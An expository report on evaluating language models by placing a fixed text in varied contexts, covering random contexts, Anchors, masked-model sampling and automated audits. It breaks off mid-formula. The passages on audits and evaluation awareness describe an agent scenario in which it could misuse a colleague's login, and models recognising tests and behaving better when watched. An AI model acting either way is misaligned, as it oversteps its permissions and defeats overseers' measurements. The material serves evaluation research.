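# Varying the context around a fixed text when evaluating language models

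## Fixed text, surrounding context and the averaged score

Language models are computer programs that take in text and produce more text. Evaluators test them, before and after release, to measure how often they answer correctly, refuse, invent facts or go beyond what a user asked for. Most tests start from a particular question or request, but the response depends on the model's whole input, which usually includes more than the request. The input may also contain standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, and any files or program output added during it.

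One way to handle this dependence is to place the same request, word for word, in many different contexts, score the response in each, and average the scores. How well the average reflects the model's behavior in ordinary use depends on where the contexts come from, and evaluators disagree about which source to use.

### The same question in three settings

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems in several settings. Gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, correctly answered 78.3% of the graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set when each question stood alone. Its score fell to 57.6% when a long extract from Shakespeare's plays came before the question, and to 72.5% when the question came second in a chat, after the model had dealt with an unrelated problem. With the Shakespeare extract, the model also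 wrote only about a third as much reasoning before answering as it did when the question stood alone.

A two-turn chat is still much shorter than a long working session. The researchers tested longer chats with two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, on a set of mathematics problems, and the written reasoning became gradually shorter as the number of turns increased. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for example, scored 89.6% on the science questions both with and without the plays, and 88.7% on the second turn.

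Shakespeare is irrelevant to a science question, but in ordinary conversation the context is often relevant to the request, and sometimes the request makes no sense without it. For example, a user may name a budget, turn down two suggestions and then write "Which one would you choose?" In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last user message in each of 180 real conversations twice, once with the whole conversation before it and once without. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does next, such as recommending something different or asking for clarification instead of answering. Differences in wording or detail did not count. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Tannenbaum works for a company, Aiso, and used another language model to compare the answers without checking its judgments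 against those of human readers.

### Notation

The fixed text, *t*, is the wording that the evaluator holds constant. The context, *c*, is everything else in the model's input: earlier conversation, instructions, and any text before or after *t*. The prefix is the part of an input or conversation that comes before the model's response. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by running commands and reading the results, so its context grows as it works. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the context at each step as all the messages so far, which include the agent's own earlier output.

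The score *s(c, t)* is a number assigned to the model's response when *t* appears in *c*. It might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grade from 1 to 10 for how far an agent overstepped its instructions. Most models choose their words partly by chance, so the same *c* and *t* can produce different responses. An evaluator may draw several responses and use their mean score as *s(c, t)*.

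Two distributions matter. The context distribution, *Q*, is the rule or source from which the evaluator draws contexts, with the probability of each. The target population, *P*, consists of the contexts in which *t*, or text like it, will occur in real use, weighted by how often each occurs. The evaluator draws *n* contexts from *Q* and computes the averaged score:

A = ( s(c₁, t) + s(c₂, t) + … + s(cₙ, t) ) / n

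Evaluators use many contexts because any single choice is arbitrary and may be unlucky. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made an early, large-scale argument of this kind about the wording of instructions. They ran 20 models, now old, on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that the ranking of the models could change substantially from one paraphrase to the next. One model, T0pp, came first on a task under one wording and ninth under another. They proposed scoring models over a set of paraphrases. Here the wording of *t* stays fixed and its context varies, but the reason for averaging is the same.

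Write μ(Q) for the expected score when *c* comes from *Q*, and μ(P) for the expected score when *c* comes from *P*. As *n* grows, with independent draws, A converges to μ(Q). It does not converge to μ(P), which is what most readers of a test result want to know, unless the two happen to be equal. The total error splits accordingly:

A − μ(P) = ( A − μ(Q) ) + ( μ(Q) − μ(P) )

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluator draws more contexts from the same distribution. The second is the representativeness error, which comes from the difference between *Q* and *P* and so stays the same size however many contexts the evaluator draws.

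Tannenbaum's study has both. We can score a conversation 1 if the two answers differ materially and 0 if they do not. (Each conversation has its own last message, so the average runs over pairs of context and message, but the same logic applies.) Tannenbaum drew 90 conversations from a commercial collection and 90 from PRISM, a public dataset. Answers changed in 68.5% of the commercial conversations and 35.4% of the PRISM ones, but PRISM supplied nearly three quarters of the conversations that qualified for the study. Counting the 180 sampled conversations equally gives an average of 53.3%. Reweighting them, so that each counts in proportion to the share of the qualifying pool it represents, gives the 44.7% quoted above. Sampling thousands more conversations, still half from each source, would not have closed the gap between the two averages.

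They would have reduced the sampling error, which is large here: the 95% interval around 44.7% runs from 33.8% to 56.1%. An evaluator can estimate sampling error from the sample alone, but not representativeness error. Tannenbaum could correct for part of the latter only because the make-up of the pool was known. The correction also doesn't cover conversations outside the pool. The study excluded conversations in languages other than English, those whose last message was longer than 96 words, and high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests. If those belong to the target population, the reweighted figure still has an error of unknown size.

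### Tokens and two kinds of language model

Several ways of producing contexts rely on how language models work. A model handles text as a sequence of tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) explains that tokens correspond roughly to words, but some words are split into pieces. For example, "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, between about 30,000 and 250,000 in the models surveyed. An evaluator who picks tokens from this vocabulary at random gets a random-token context.

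A masked language model learns by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In "The plumber ____ the leak before noon", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and "fixed" would get a high probability because "leak" comes after the gap. A left-to-right language model, which Chang and Bergen call autoregressive, learns to predict the next token from only the preceding ones. After "The plumber", its input doesn't yet include "leak", so "arrived" would be as plausible as "fixed". Today's chat assistants and coding agents are mostly left-to-right models with further training.

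The difference matters when a model has to write the context around a fixed text. A masked model can propose words on either side of *t*, but a basic left-to-right model can only continue the text it is given. To write a passage that leads up to *t*, it needs an extra technique called infilling, which is writing the missing parts of a text to fit the given parts.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one language model (the auditor) plays the user and the environment, and another (the judge) scores the conduct of the tested model (the target). The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The evaluator gives the auditor a short seed instruction that names the type of audit. The auditor builds a scenario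 around it and talks to the target over many turns (up to 30 in the paper's experiments). When the target calls a tool, for instance to open a file, the auditor makes up the result. At the end, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions.

A seed can be quite specific. In one from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the user asks a coding agent to upload some work, the agent's own login fails, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. The judge checks whether the agent uses the colleague's login.

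Audits fit the notation above only loosely. The auditor writes each turn in reply to the target, so two targets that start from the same seed end up in different contexts, and *Q* depends partly on the model under test. Often there is also no strictly fixed text, because the evaluator holds the seed constant, which the target never sees, and the auditor words the request differently each time.

### Evaluation awareness and realism win rate

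A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. Some definitions, such as the one from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), also include the resulting change in behaviour. Recognition and behaviour are better kept separate, since a model may notice a test and behave as before. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) draws the same distinction, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

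Evaluators commonly measure this recognition in two ways. They count how often the model remarks, unprompted, that the situation looks like a test, or they show a model transcripts and ask which are tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the count as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the prompted measure as probably closer to an upper bound. The two measures can differ widely. In coding tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from real use when asked.

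The realism win rate is a prompted measure. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compute it by pairing a test transcript with each of a set of real ones and asking a judge model to pick out the test in each pair. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly rates the test transcript as more realistic. A judge that guessed at random would produce a rate of about 50%.

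In practice, 50% is not always the right target, because the rate depends heavily on which real transcripts are in the comparison set. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, chats in which users had made harmful requests were rated the least realistic. One remedy is to run real transcripts through the same comparison and use their score as the target. Lim and Neo did this and got 43%, so the 42% for their test transcripts looks much better than it would against an assumed 50%.

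### Plausible, diverse and representative

Evaluators often ask for contexts that are "realistic and varied", a phrase that covers three properties. A context is plausible if it could occur in real use. A set of contexts is diverse if it includes many kinds of context, and representative if each kind makes up the same share of the set as it does of real use.

Suppose the fixed text is "Why is this so slow?", and people ask it about many things, from web pages to delivery vans. A hundred plausible chats between a student and a model about one sorting exercise would cover only one kind of context and give it far too much weight in the averaged score.

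A set of contexts can be diverse without reflecting how often different contexts occur in real use. For example, the question could be placed after each of a hundred strange texts, such as a page of random tokens, a legal contract with a table of tide times in the middle, or a chess game with the moves shuffled. Users are unlikely to have produced any of these.

A set that is representative but neither plausible nor varied is harder to picture, because a set that matched real use exactly would contain only conversations that had occurred, and so would also be plausible. Evaluators never match real use that closely, and instead match the shares of a few broad kinds of conversation. Suppose 97% of the people who ask a company's support assistant the question are waiting for a password reset and 3% for a refund. An evaluator fills in a template 97 times for the reset and 3 times for the refund,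 but a mistake in the template dates every reply a week before the message it answers. The resulting set has the right shares, but it has almost no variety, and none of its conversations could have taken place.

With real records, the choice is usually between diversity and representativeness. Lim and Neo wanted 100 sessions from a pool of 716 real coding sessions. A random draw would have taken about 31 from a single software project that dominated the pool. Instead, they took one session from each project in turn, with at most four from any project, and ended up with 41 projects. All 100 sessions were plausible because they were real. The set was more diverse than a random draw but less representative of the pool, so a score averaged over it gives the dominant project much less weight than it had in the pool.

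### Where the contexts should come from

The surrounding context can come from three main sources. The first is random or unrelated text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), for example, pads the input of agents with random tokens or long passages on other subjects. The second is a language model that writes context to fit the fixed text, much as the auditor in Petri builds a scenario around its seed. The third is records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* runs a new model on contexts from production and uses the rate of misbehaviour it finds as a forecast of the rate after release.

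## The case for random or unrelated surrounding text

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent is more likely to skip a safety check after "Just do it" than after "Please go ahead". People tend to write "Just do it" when the agent has already asked them several questions, so comparing the two phrases in records of real use would also compare impatient conversations with calm ones. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing contexts at random and testing each phrase in every context. Any difference between the two average scores, beyond sampling error, then comes from the wording.

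The best argument for random contexts is the one for randomised drug trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug so that the sicker patients don't all end up in one group. The argument also applies to passages of real text, as long as the evaluator picks them without regard to the fixed text.

Random contexts have practical advantages too. The evaluator knows the context distribution exactly. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each context consists of 100 uniform draws, every possible context has a probability of 1 in 50,000¹⁰⁰. Another laboratory can recreate the same contexts from the vocabulary, the context length and the random seed, without seeing anyone's private conversations. Because no second model writes the contexts, the phrases and plots that such a model tends to repeat don't get into the test. Generating the contexts also takes almost no compute, although the evaluator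 still has to run the tested model on each one.

### Five constructions

The table shows what each construction might put before the fixed text "Why is this so slow?" if the original context was "I moved the photos to the new server last night".

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | ribly Oslo }} quar 417 ente Thursday üs herd _get |
| Tokens drawn by frequency | the , of and a to in . was the |
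| Words replaced by a placeholder | UNK moved the UNK to UNK new UNK last UNK |
| Real text with its words shuffled | night the moved server to photos last the I new |
| Unrelated real passage | The lighthouse keeper died in 1871 and left no children. |

Drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary preserves only the length of the context. Most of a vocabulary consists of rare words, fragments of words and bits of computer code, so ordinary words hardly ever appear. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "the" would appear in about one 100-token context in 500.

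Drawing tokens by frequency restores the usual share of common words, but the result still has no grammar or topic. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, tested two language models on synthetic sequences in which the order of the tokens carried no information. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell as the context grew, at a rate comparable to that for natural text. Because the length of a random context can affect a model's predictions, an evaluator who compares two fixed texts should give them random contexts of the same length.

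Replacing words in the context with placeholders leaves the remaining words in their original positions, but it removes the meaning of the replaced words and usually breaks the grammar. The evaluator starts from an existing text and either keeps or replaces each word, so a ten-word context has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and a computer can go through all of them.

Shuffling a context keeps all its words and most of its topic. A reader of the shuffled example in the table can still tell that it concerns photos and a server, but not who moved what or where. Shuffled text therefore helps test whether a model responds to the word order of a context or only to the words themselves.

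An unrelated passage keeps its grammar, meaning and internal order but has no connection to the fixed text. Rodionov and colleagues, for example, put Shakespeare extracts before science questions. The evaluator can still state the distribution exactly, as an equal chance for each passage on a published list. But the passages have the style and subjects of their source, so an average over extracts from plays may not hold for web pages or legal contracts.

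### Anchors

The Anchors method makes the most systematic use of such perturbed text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Nothing Else Matters* to explain single decisions of a classifier, a program that sorts texts or images into categories. An anchor is a set of words from the input that is enough to keep the decision the same, with high probability, when the other words change.

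The method fits the notation of the previous section. The anchor is the fixed text (its words need not be next to each other), and all the other words are the context. The score is 1 if the classifier makes the same decision as it did for the original text and 0 if it doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues call the expected score the precision of the anchor:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the texts that contain A

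Here *f* is the classifier, *x* the original text, *z* a changed version of it, and *D* the distribution of changed versions. An anchor containing every word in the text has a precision of 1 but explains nothing. The method therefore looks for the shortest anchor with a precision of at least 1 − ε, where ε is usually 0.05. Short anchors also tend to have higher coverage, meaning that more documents contain them.

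*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives an example from a set of restaurant reviews: "The selection on the menu is great, and so is the food ..." A classifier labelled this review positive. The anchor consisted of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" and had a precision of 0.97. All four words appeared in 12% of the reviews.

The definition leaves the choice of *D* to the user, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose it differently for different tasks. To explain why a model identified a zebra in a photograph, they kept some patches and filled the rest with a random other image. They admitted that the results looked nothing like real pictures, but argued that this method gave more robust explanations than covering the rest with grey. For a model that answers questions about pictures, they generated questions with a bigram model, in which each word depends only on the one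 before it.

The model had answered "banana" to "What is the mustache made of?", and the generated questions showed that the anchor was the single word "What". If that word was in the question, the model answered "banana" about 95% of the time, even when the question was about the ground or a bed. The original question alone could not have shown this, because it contained both "What" and "mustache", and either word might have produced the answer.

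For text, the official software uses placeholders by default. Lopardo and colleagues describe its sampling step, which starts by making *n* copies of the text. For each word outside the anchor, the software draws a number from a binomial distribution with probability one half, picks that many copies at random, and replaces the word with "UNK" in those copies. They proved that this is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for every non-anchor word in every copy and replacing the word if the coin lands heads.

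Finding the best anchor is harder, because a text of *b* words has 2ᵇ − 1 possible anchors. The software therefore builds one up a word at a time. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, describe the loop:

1. Start with an empty anchor.
2. Form a candidate by adding each unused word in turn, and estimate the precision of every candidate from sampled copies.
3. If any candidate reaches the required precision, return the one with the highest coverage. If none does, keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

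Running the classifier on the copies takes nearly all the time. On the same task of separating positive comments from negative ones, Yu and colleagues found that one explanation took an average of 32 seconds for a random forest, a relatively small classifier, and 513 seconds for the language model Llama 3 8B. They cut the 513 seconds to 59 by storing partly built anchors and reusing them for similar texts, which reduced the number of samples by 87%.

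### A six-word example

A hypothetical classifier labels a text positive if it contains "great", unless it also contains "slow" but not "really". It labels the review "Slow service but really great soup" positive because the review contains all three words.

If the anchor is "great", the other five words each have an even chance of becoming "UNK", which gives 32 equally likely versions. One of them is "Slow service UNK UNK great soup", which the classifier labels negative because "slow" has survived and "really" hasn't. This combination occurs in a quarter of the versions, so the precision of "great" is 24/32, or 0.75. The same count for other candidates gives:

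| Anchor | Versions | Labelled positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 32 | 24 | 0.75 |
| really | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| service, but, or soup (each alone) | 32 | 12 | 0.375 |
| slow | 32 | 8 | 0.25 |
| great + really | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| great + service | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| great + slow | 16 | 8 | 0.50 |

No single word reaches 0.95. The search keeps "great", tries each of the other words with it, and stops at "great" and "really".

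This answer depends on the coin tosses as well as on the classifier. Suppose *D* were a collection of real reviews, and only 2% of those containing "great" also contained "slow" without "really". The precision of "great" alone would then be 0.98, and the search would stop after one word. The classifier is the same in both cases, but placeholders make a rare combination common and so give it much more weight in the average.

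Lopardo and colleagues found that repeating a word can remove it from the explanation, even though the classifier still depends on it as much as before. Consider a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times in the review, the coin tosses erase all four copies with probability 1/16, so an anchor consisting of "good" alone has a precision of about 0.94 and fails the test. With a fifth "very", the probability drops to 1/32, the precision rises to about 0.97, and "good" passes without "very". The official software did this in practice too. Lopardo and colleagues could predict exactly when the word would vanish because the sampling is only a series of coin tosses, which shows the value of a known distribution.

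They also discuss a more basic objection, which they credit to Hase and colleagues (2021). Replacing words with a fixed placeholder produces meaningless sentences, and a classifier may behave oddly on text unlike its usual input. Their defence is partly specific to the classifiers they studied, which use weighted counts of the words in a document and ignore word order. "UNK" isn't in the vocabulary of such a classifier, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

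They also repeated one experiment with replacement words from BERT, a masked language model, instead of "UNK". They had predicted which words would be in the anchor from how strongly each word affects the classifier's output, and they measured the overlap between predicted and actual anchors (the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap averaged 0.83 with BERT, about as good as with placeholders, which supported their account of how Anchors chooses words. However, the anchors were longer with BERT, and the procedure took ten times as long.

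The check used only one three-layer network and 50 restaurant reviews, and it provides little evidence about language models that read words in order. For these models, "UNK" is just another piece of text, so the argument that it amounts to a deletion no longer applies.

### Random contexts as a control

Researchers also compare a text's real context with random ones to find out what the real context contributes. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) does this for adjective order. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", though context can reverse the preference, for example when the speaker is contrasting a wooden box with a plastic one. The researchers collected 9,396 sentences with two adjectives before a noun and tested Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Their score was the log probability the model gave to the original order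 minus the log probability it gave to the swapped order.

They computed each phrase's score in three settings: with only "The" before it, after its true context, and after contexts from other sentences in the collection. For the third, they averaged the score over a random sample of 500 contexts. They then subtracted the first score from each of the other two to measure how much the context had added.

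The true context improved the score in 65.1% of cases, and the random contexts did so in 39.6% on average. Unrelated words were therefore enough to strengthen the model's preference for the original order in about two fifths of the phrases. Only the true context helped in 33.2% of cases, which leaves 31.9% in which both helped. Without the random contexts as a control, the researchers might have credited all of the 65.1% to the meaning of the true context.

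Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, used the same control for generic sentences, which generalise without a word such as "all" or "most", as in their example "Yellow potatoes have white flowers". They tested each sentence with "all", "most", "some" or none of these at the start, and checked which version made the end of the sentence easiest for a model to predict. They counted the model as correct if this was the version the writer had used.

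With the largest model tested, accuracy on generic sentences increased by 20% over the first 20 tokens of real preceding text, or roughly one sentence. Accuracy on sentences with "all", "most" or "some" increased less. When the researchers instead took the preceding text from other documents of the same source (web pages or Reddit comments), accuracy did not improve for any of the four versions. They plot this control for their smallest model, Mistral 7B. With 32 tokens of the true context, that model's accuracy on generic sentences rose from 34% to 43%, so model size doesn't explain the difference between true and random contexts.

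Both comparisons divide the effect of the true context into two parts:

true context − no context = (true context − random contexts) + (random contexts − no context)

Each term is the score in that setting, and "random contexts" is the average score across those contexts. The first bracket is the effect of having the right text in front of the phrase, which these studies are meant to measure. The second is the effect of having some text of this sort there.

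The meaning of "right" depends on the control. Passages from other documents are as grammatical as the true context but usually differ from it in topic, vocabulary and every other detail, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. To isolate the effect of word order, Barenholtz scrambled the words of the true context. The procedure reveals progressively more of the text before a given passage, records how much each addition lowers perplexity, and subtracts the reduction that the same words produce when scrambled. In ten collections of natural text, the remainder shrank roughly in inverse proportion to distance and was still above zero almost 1,000 tokens back. In synthetic sequences it was near zero at all distances, so the subtraction had removed the fall in perplexity that comes merely from having more tokens.

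Shuffling has its own sampling error, because one scrambled order may help more than another. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on a smaller sample with 20 scrambled orders for each passage and got the same average rate of decline. More shuffling wouldn't help at very short distances, because there is almost no other way to order one or two words. The analysis leaves out distances below ten tokens.

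A control of this kind doesn't estimate how a model behaves in use, because it removes the connection between a text and its context on purpose, and in use that connection is nearly always there. We can write the score as a sum of three parts:

s(c, t) = a(t) + b(c) + i(c, t)

The first part depends only on the fixed text, the second only on the context, and the third, the interaction, on the combination of the two. If the interaction were always zero, two fixed texts would differ by the same amount in any set of contexts, so random contexts would work as well as real ones for comparing them. For instance, "Just do it" might add five percentage points to the rate of skipped checks in every context. The rate estimated from random contexts could still be wrong, because the average of *b(c)* over them may be far from its average over real ones.

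In the results on adjectives and generic sentences, the true context helped where the average random one did not, so the interaction between text and context is often not zero. In conversation, this interaction can be most of the effect. After a page of random tokens, "Which one would you choose?" has no options to refer to, and a sensible model would ask what the user means. Testing a thousand such contexts would give a very precise estimate of how often the model asks for clarification, but not of how it chooses when there are options.

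## The case for plausible text written by a language model

A language model can write a context in which the fixed text makes sense, unlike a random context. If an evaluator asks it for a conversation that ends with "Which one would you choose?", the conversation will normally include some options for the tested model to choose between, such as three second-hand cars.

The argument for having a language model write the contexts is that a test should use inputs that could occur. In the notation of the first section, the evaluator sets *Q* to *p(c | t)*, the probability a language model gives to the context *c* when the input contains the fixed text *t*. The model learned its probabilities from a large amount of human writing, so contexts in which *t* usually appears should come up more often than unusual ones. As with random contexts, the evaluator doesn't need private conversations and can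 test a text that doesn't yet appear in any record.

The approach depends on *p(c | t)* being close to real use and on the evaluator being able to sample from it, which is harder than it sounds.

### Filling masks around the fixed text

Masked language models can write on both sides of a text, so they are the obvious place to start. For the fixed text "Why is this so slow?", the procedure is:

1. Place masks, which are blanks that each stand for a hidden token, before the fixed text, after it, or both.
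2. Choose how many masks to use.
3. Run the model to get its probabilities for the token at each mask.
4. Draw a token from these probabilities for one or more of the masks and write it in.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no masks are left, then start again for the next context.

The evaluator never masks *t*, so it stays the same word for word.

In BERT and similar models, each mask stands for exactly one token, so the number of masks fixes the length of the context. An evaluator who wants contexts of different lengths has to draw that number at random. The number of masks can also affect which words the model predicts. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two recent models that generate text by filling in masks, on questions with one-token answers. They added masks after the answer and scored only the answer. LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily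 as they added masks, and Dream's fell by 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 added masks.

Both models also did best when the relevant information was close to the masked question. If the same is true when they write contexts, the opening of a long context may have little to do with a fixed text at its end.

### Why the words may not fit together

The quickest method is to fill all the masks from a single run of the model. Suppose that in "We flew to ____ ____ last spring" the blanks stand for "New York" half the time and "San Francisco" the other half. The model correctly gives "New" and "San" a probability of 0.5 each at the first mask, and "York" and "Francisco" 0.5 each at the second. If the evaluator draws the two words independently, the four combinations are equally likely, so half of the contexts mention "New Francisco" or "San York".

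A better model wouldn't fix this. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that even when the prediction at each position is exact, multiplying the predictions generally gives the wrong probabilities for combinations of dependent tokens. Taking the most likely token at each mask can also miss the most likely combination. In an example from *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025), 34 of 100 sequences begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. A is the more common first token and B the more common second token, so choosing each token separately gives AB, even though A′B is the most frequent pair.

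The problem is worst for neighbouring words. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, hid two tokens in each of 1,000 English sentences and measured how well BERT's independent predictions fitted the original pair. On one dataset the perplexity was 19 when the two tokens were at random positions and 75 when they were adjacent. They also built a joint distribution for each pair that stayed as close as possible to BERT's one-mask predictions, which lowered the perplexity to 13 and 22. But this took over 28,000 runs of BERT for each pair, so it isn't practical for writing whole contexts.

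Filling the masks in sequence takes less computation. Once "New" is in place, the next run gives "York" nearly all the probability. Brooks, Calef and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models*, showed that the usual way of doing this assumes that masks in later positions don't affect the prediction for the next word. In practice they probably do. Their correction subtracts the log probability that the model gives to the mask symbol at the position being filled, and requires no extra runs. With two tokens missing, BERT recovered the original pair in 28.8% of cases with the correction and 26.4% without. With RoBERTa, a model of the same type, the uncorrected method did better.

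These percentages don't measure how many of the fillings were good, because a filling can differ from the original and still make sense. They suggest that the order of filling and the treatment of the remaining masks affect which contexts the evaluator gets.

### Resampling one position at a time

Filling in sequence also has the drawback that the model chooses the first word when most of the others are still blank, and can't revise it later. Gibbs sampling lets every word change. Starting from any filling, the evaluator masks one position, draws a new token given all the others, and repeats this many times. Wang and Cho applied the procedure to BERT in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019).

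If the starting text contains "San York", the first update may mask "San" and replace it with "New". Replacing one word at a time also makes it hard for "New York" to change to "San Francisco", because it would first have to become "New Francisco" or "San York". Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, give "Papua New Guinea" as an example of a phrase in which no single word is likely to change. In some of their runs, the whole sentence stayed the same for 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is as many updates as the sentence has tokens.

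They worked around this by giving the sampler a 1 in 1,000 chance per epoch of returning to a row of masks. They also discarded the first 1,000 epochs and kept only one sentence every 500 epochs after that, which means about 5,500 updates per kept sentence for sentences of 11 tokens. A context of several hundred tokens would take far more computation. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) attributes the slowness of Gibbs sampling to its small steps when variables are strongly correlated, and proposes a sampler that can change many positions at once.

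The sentences that Yamakoshi and colleagues obtained had roughly the right vocabulary. The ranking of words by frequency correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. But some were strange, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Each word fits the words next to it, but the sentence as a whole doesn't make sense.

There is also a mathematical difficulty. Gibbs sampling assumes that all the one-position predictions come from a single joint distribution, meaning one consistent set of probabilities for whole texts. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use a counting argument to show why a masked model needn't have one. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and texts of length *L*, the counts of freely chosen numbers are:

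joint distribution: V^L − 1

one-mask predictions: L × (V^L − V^(L−1))

For two-word texts over a two-word vocabulary, the joint distribution has 3 free numbers, but the one-mask predictions have 4, and nothing in the model forces the fourth to be consistent with the other three. A left-to-right model needs exactly 3 numbers, one for the first word and two for the second.

Young and colleagues found that the contradictions are large in practice. They took sets of four word pairs, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link the words in such a set, and any seven determine the eighth. In RoBERTa, the eighth probability typically differed by a factor of about 2.2 from the value implied by the other seven. A much larger masked model, UL2-20B, gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question 14% of the time when the researchers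 changed only the pattern of masks.

Yamakoshi and colleagues had expected such contradictions to be negligible, based on earlier work on other models of this general type. They also noted that visiting the positions in different fixed orders can produce different distributions, whereas choosing each position at random produces only one. Random order therefore gives the evaluator a well-defined *Q*, but the distribution still depends on the sampling procedure as much as on BERT. If a report lists only "contexts from BERT", it omits the number of masks and the order and number of updates, all of which can change the average.

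### GibbsComplete and infilling by language modeling

Left-to-right models can help to find sentences whose parts fit locally but not as a whole. GibbsComplete, a program by Qian and Levy (2022), in *Flexible Generation from Fragmentary Linguistic Input*, completes sentences around given fragments. From "published won" it might produce "The book they just published won a prestigious award." It works as follows:

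1. Guess the length of each blank, with every length from 1 to 10 tokens equally likely, and fill the blanks with masks.
2. For 250 updates, pick a random position in the blanks and draw a replacement from BERT's 50 likeliest words.
3. For another 250 updates, pick a random position and write in the likeliest word.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 candidates, rank them by their average log probability per word under GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and keep the best.

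People rated the completions about as grammatical as those of two models trained specially for infilling. The grammatical structures were also closer to those in completions written by people.

An earlier abstract by Qian and Levy, *Flexibility in Language Production*, describes the task as computing the probability of the completion given the fragments, or *p(c | t)* in this report's notation. But GibbsComplete doesn't sample from that distribution. Steps 3 and 4 both favour the most likely wording, so sensible but slightly unusual completions tend to drop out. This is fine for someone who needs one good sentence, but an average over the ten best of 1,000 candidates gives typical contexts more weight than the model's own distribution does.

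*Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020) fills in missing text without a masked model. Its method, infilling by language modeling, replaces a passage in a document with a blank and appends the missing passage at the end, after a separator. Because the passage now comes last, a left-to-right model trained on many such examples learns to write it using the text on both sides of the blank. To get a context for *t*, the evaluator puts a blank before *t*, has the model write the answer, and moves the answer into the blank.

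The model also determines the length of the passage, so there is no need to guess how many masks to use. Because it writes the answer from left to right, its probabilities for a given arrangement of blanks always form a single joint distribution.

Donahue and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2 replace one sentence in a five-sentence story and asking people to find the machine's sentence. People failed 45% of the time, compared with 20% when BERT had filled in the sentence one mask at a time. If the machine's sentence were indistinguishable from the rest, they would fail about 80% of the time, since a random guess is right one time in five. When GPT-2 was given only the text before the gap, people failed 41% of the time, so most of the advantage over BERT came from the kind of model and little came from using the text after the gap. Generating a context that leads up to *t* is harder,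 because there may be no text before the gap.

Today an evaluator would usually ask an instruction-following model to write the text around the fixed message. For example, the evaluator could ask for a chat in which someone has moved their photos to a new server and the user's last message is "Why is this so slow?" A short program can check that the message is there word for word. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, uses a model to write test inputs and a search program to vary their features. One of its case studies has 5,600 possible combinations of features, and two others have more than 11 million each.

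Evaluators can use instructions to control the topic, length and style of the contexts, and modern models can write long, coherent ones. But this makes *Q* harder to describe, because it depends on the wording of the instruction and on training that rewarded the model for good answers. Those answers may not resemble the messages people send.

### Weighting contexts by how well they lead up to the text

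A basic left-to-right model can also produce contexts for *t* without any infilling, at least in principle. For a context that comes before *t*, Bayes' rule gives:

p(c | t) = p(c) × p(t | c) / p(t)

The evaluator can draw *c* from *p(c)* by letting the model write freely. The same model can then compute *p(t | c)*, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens of *t*, one after another, when they follow *c*. The denominator *p(t)* is the same for every context and cancels out of a weighted average. So the evaluator draws *n* contexts, gives each a weight, and computes:

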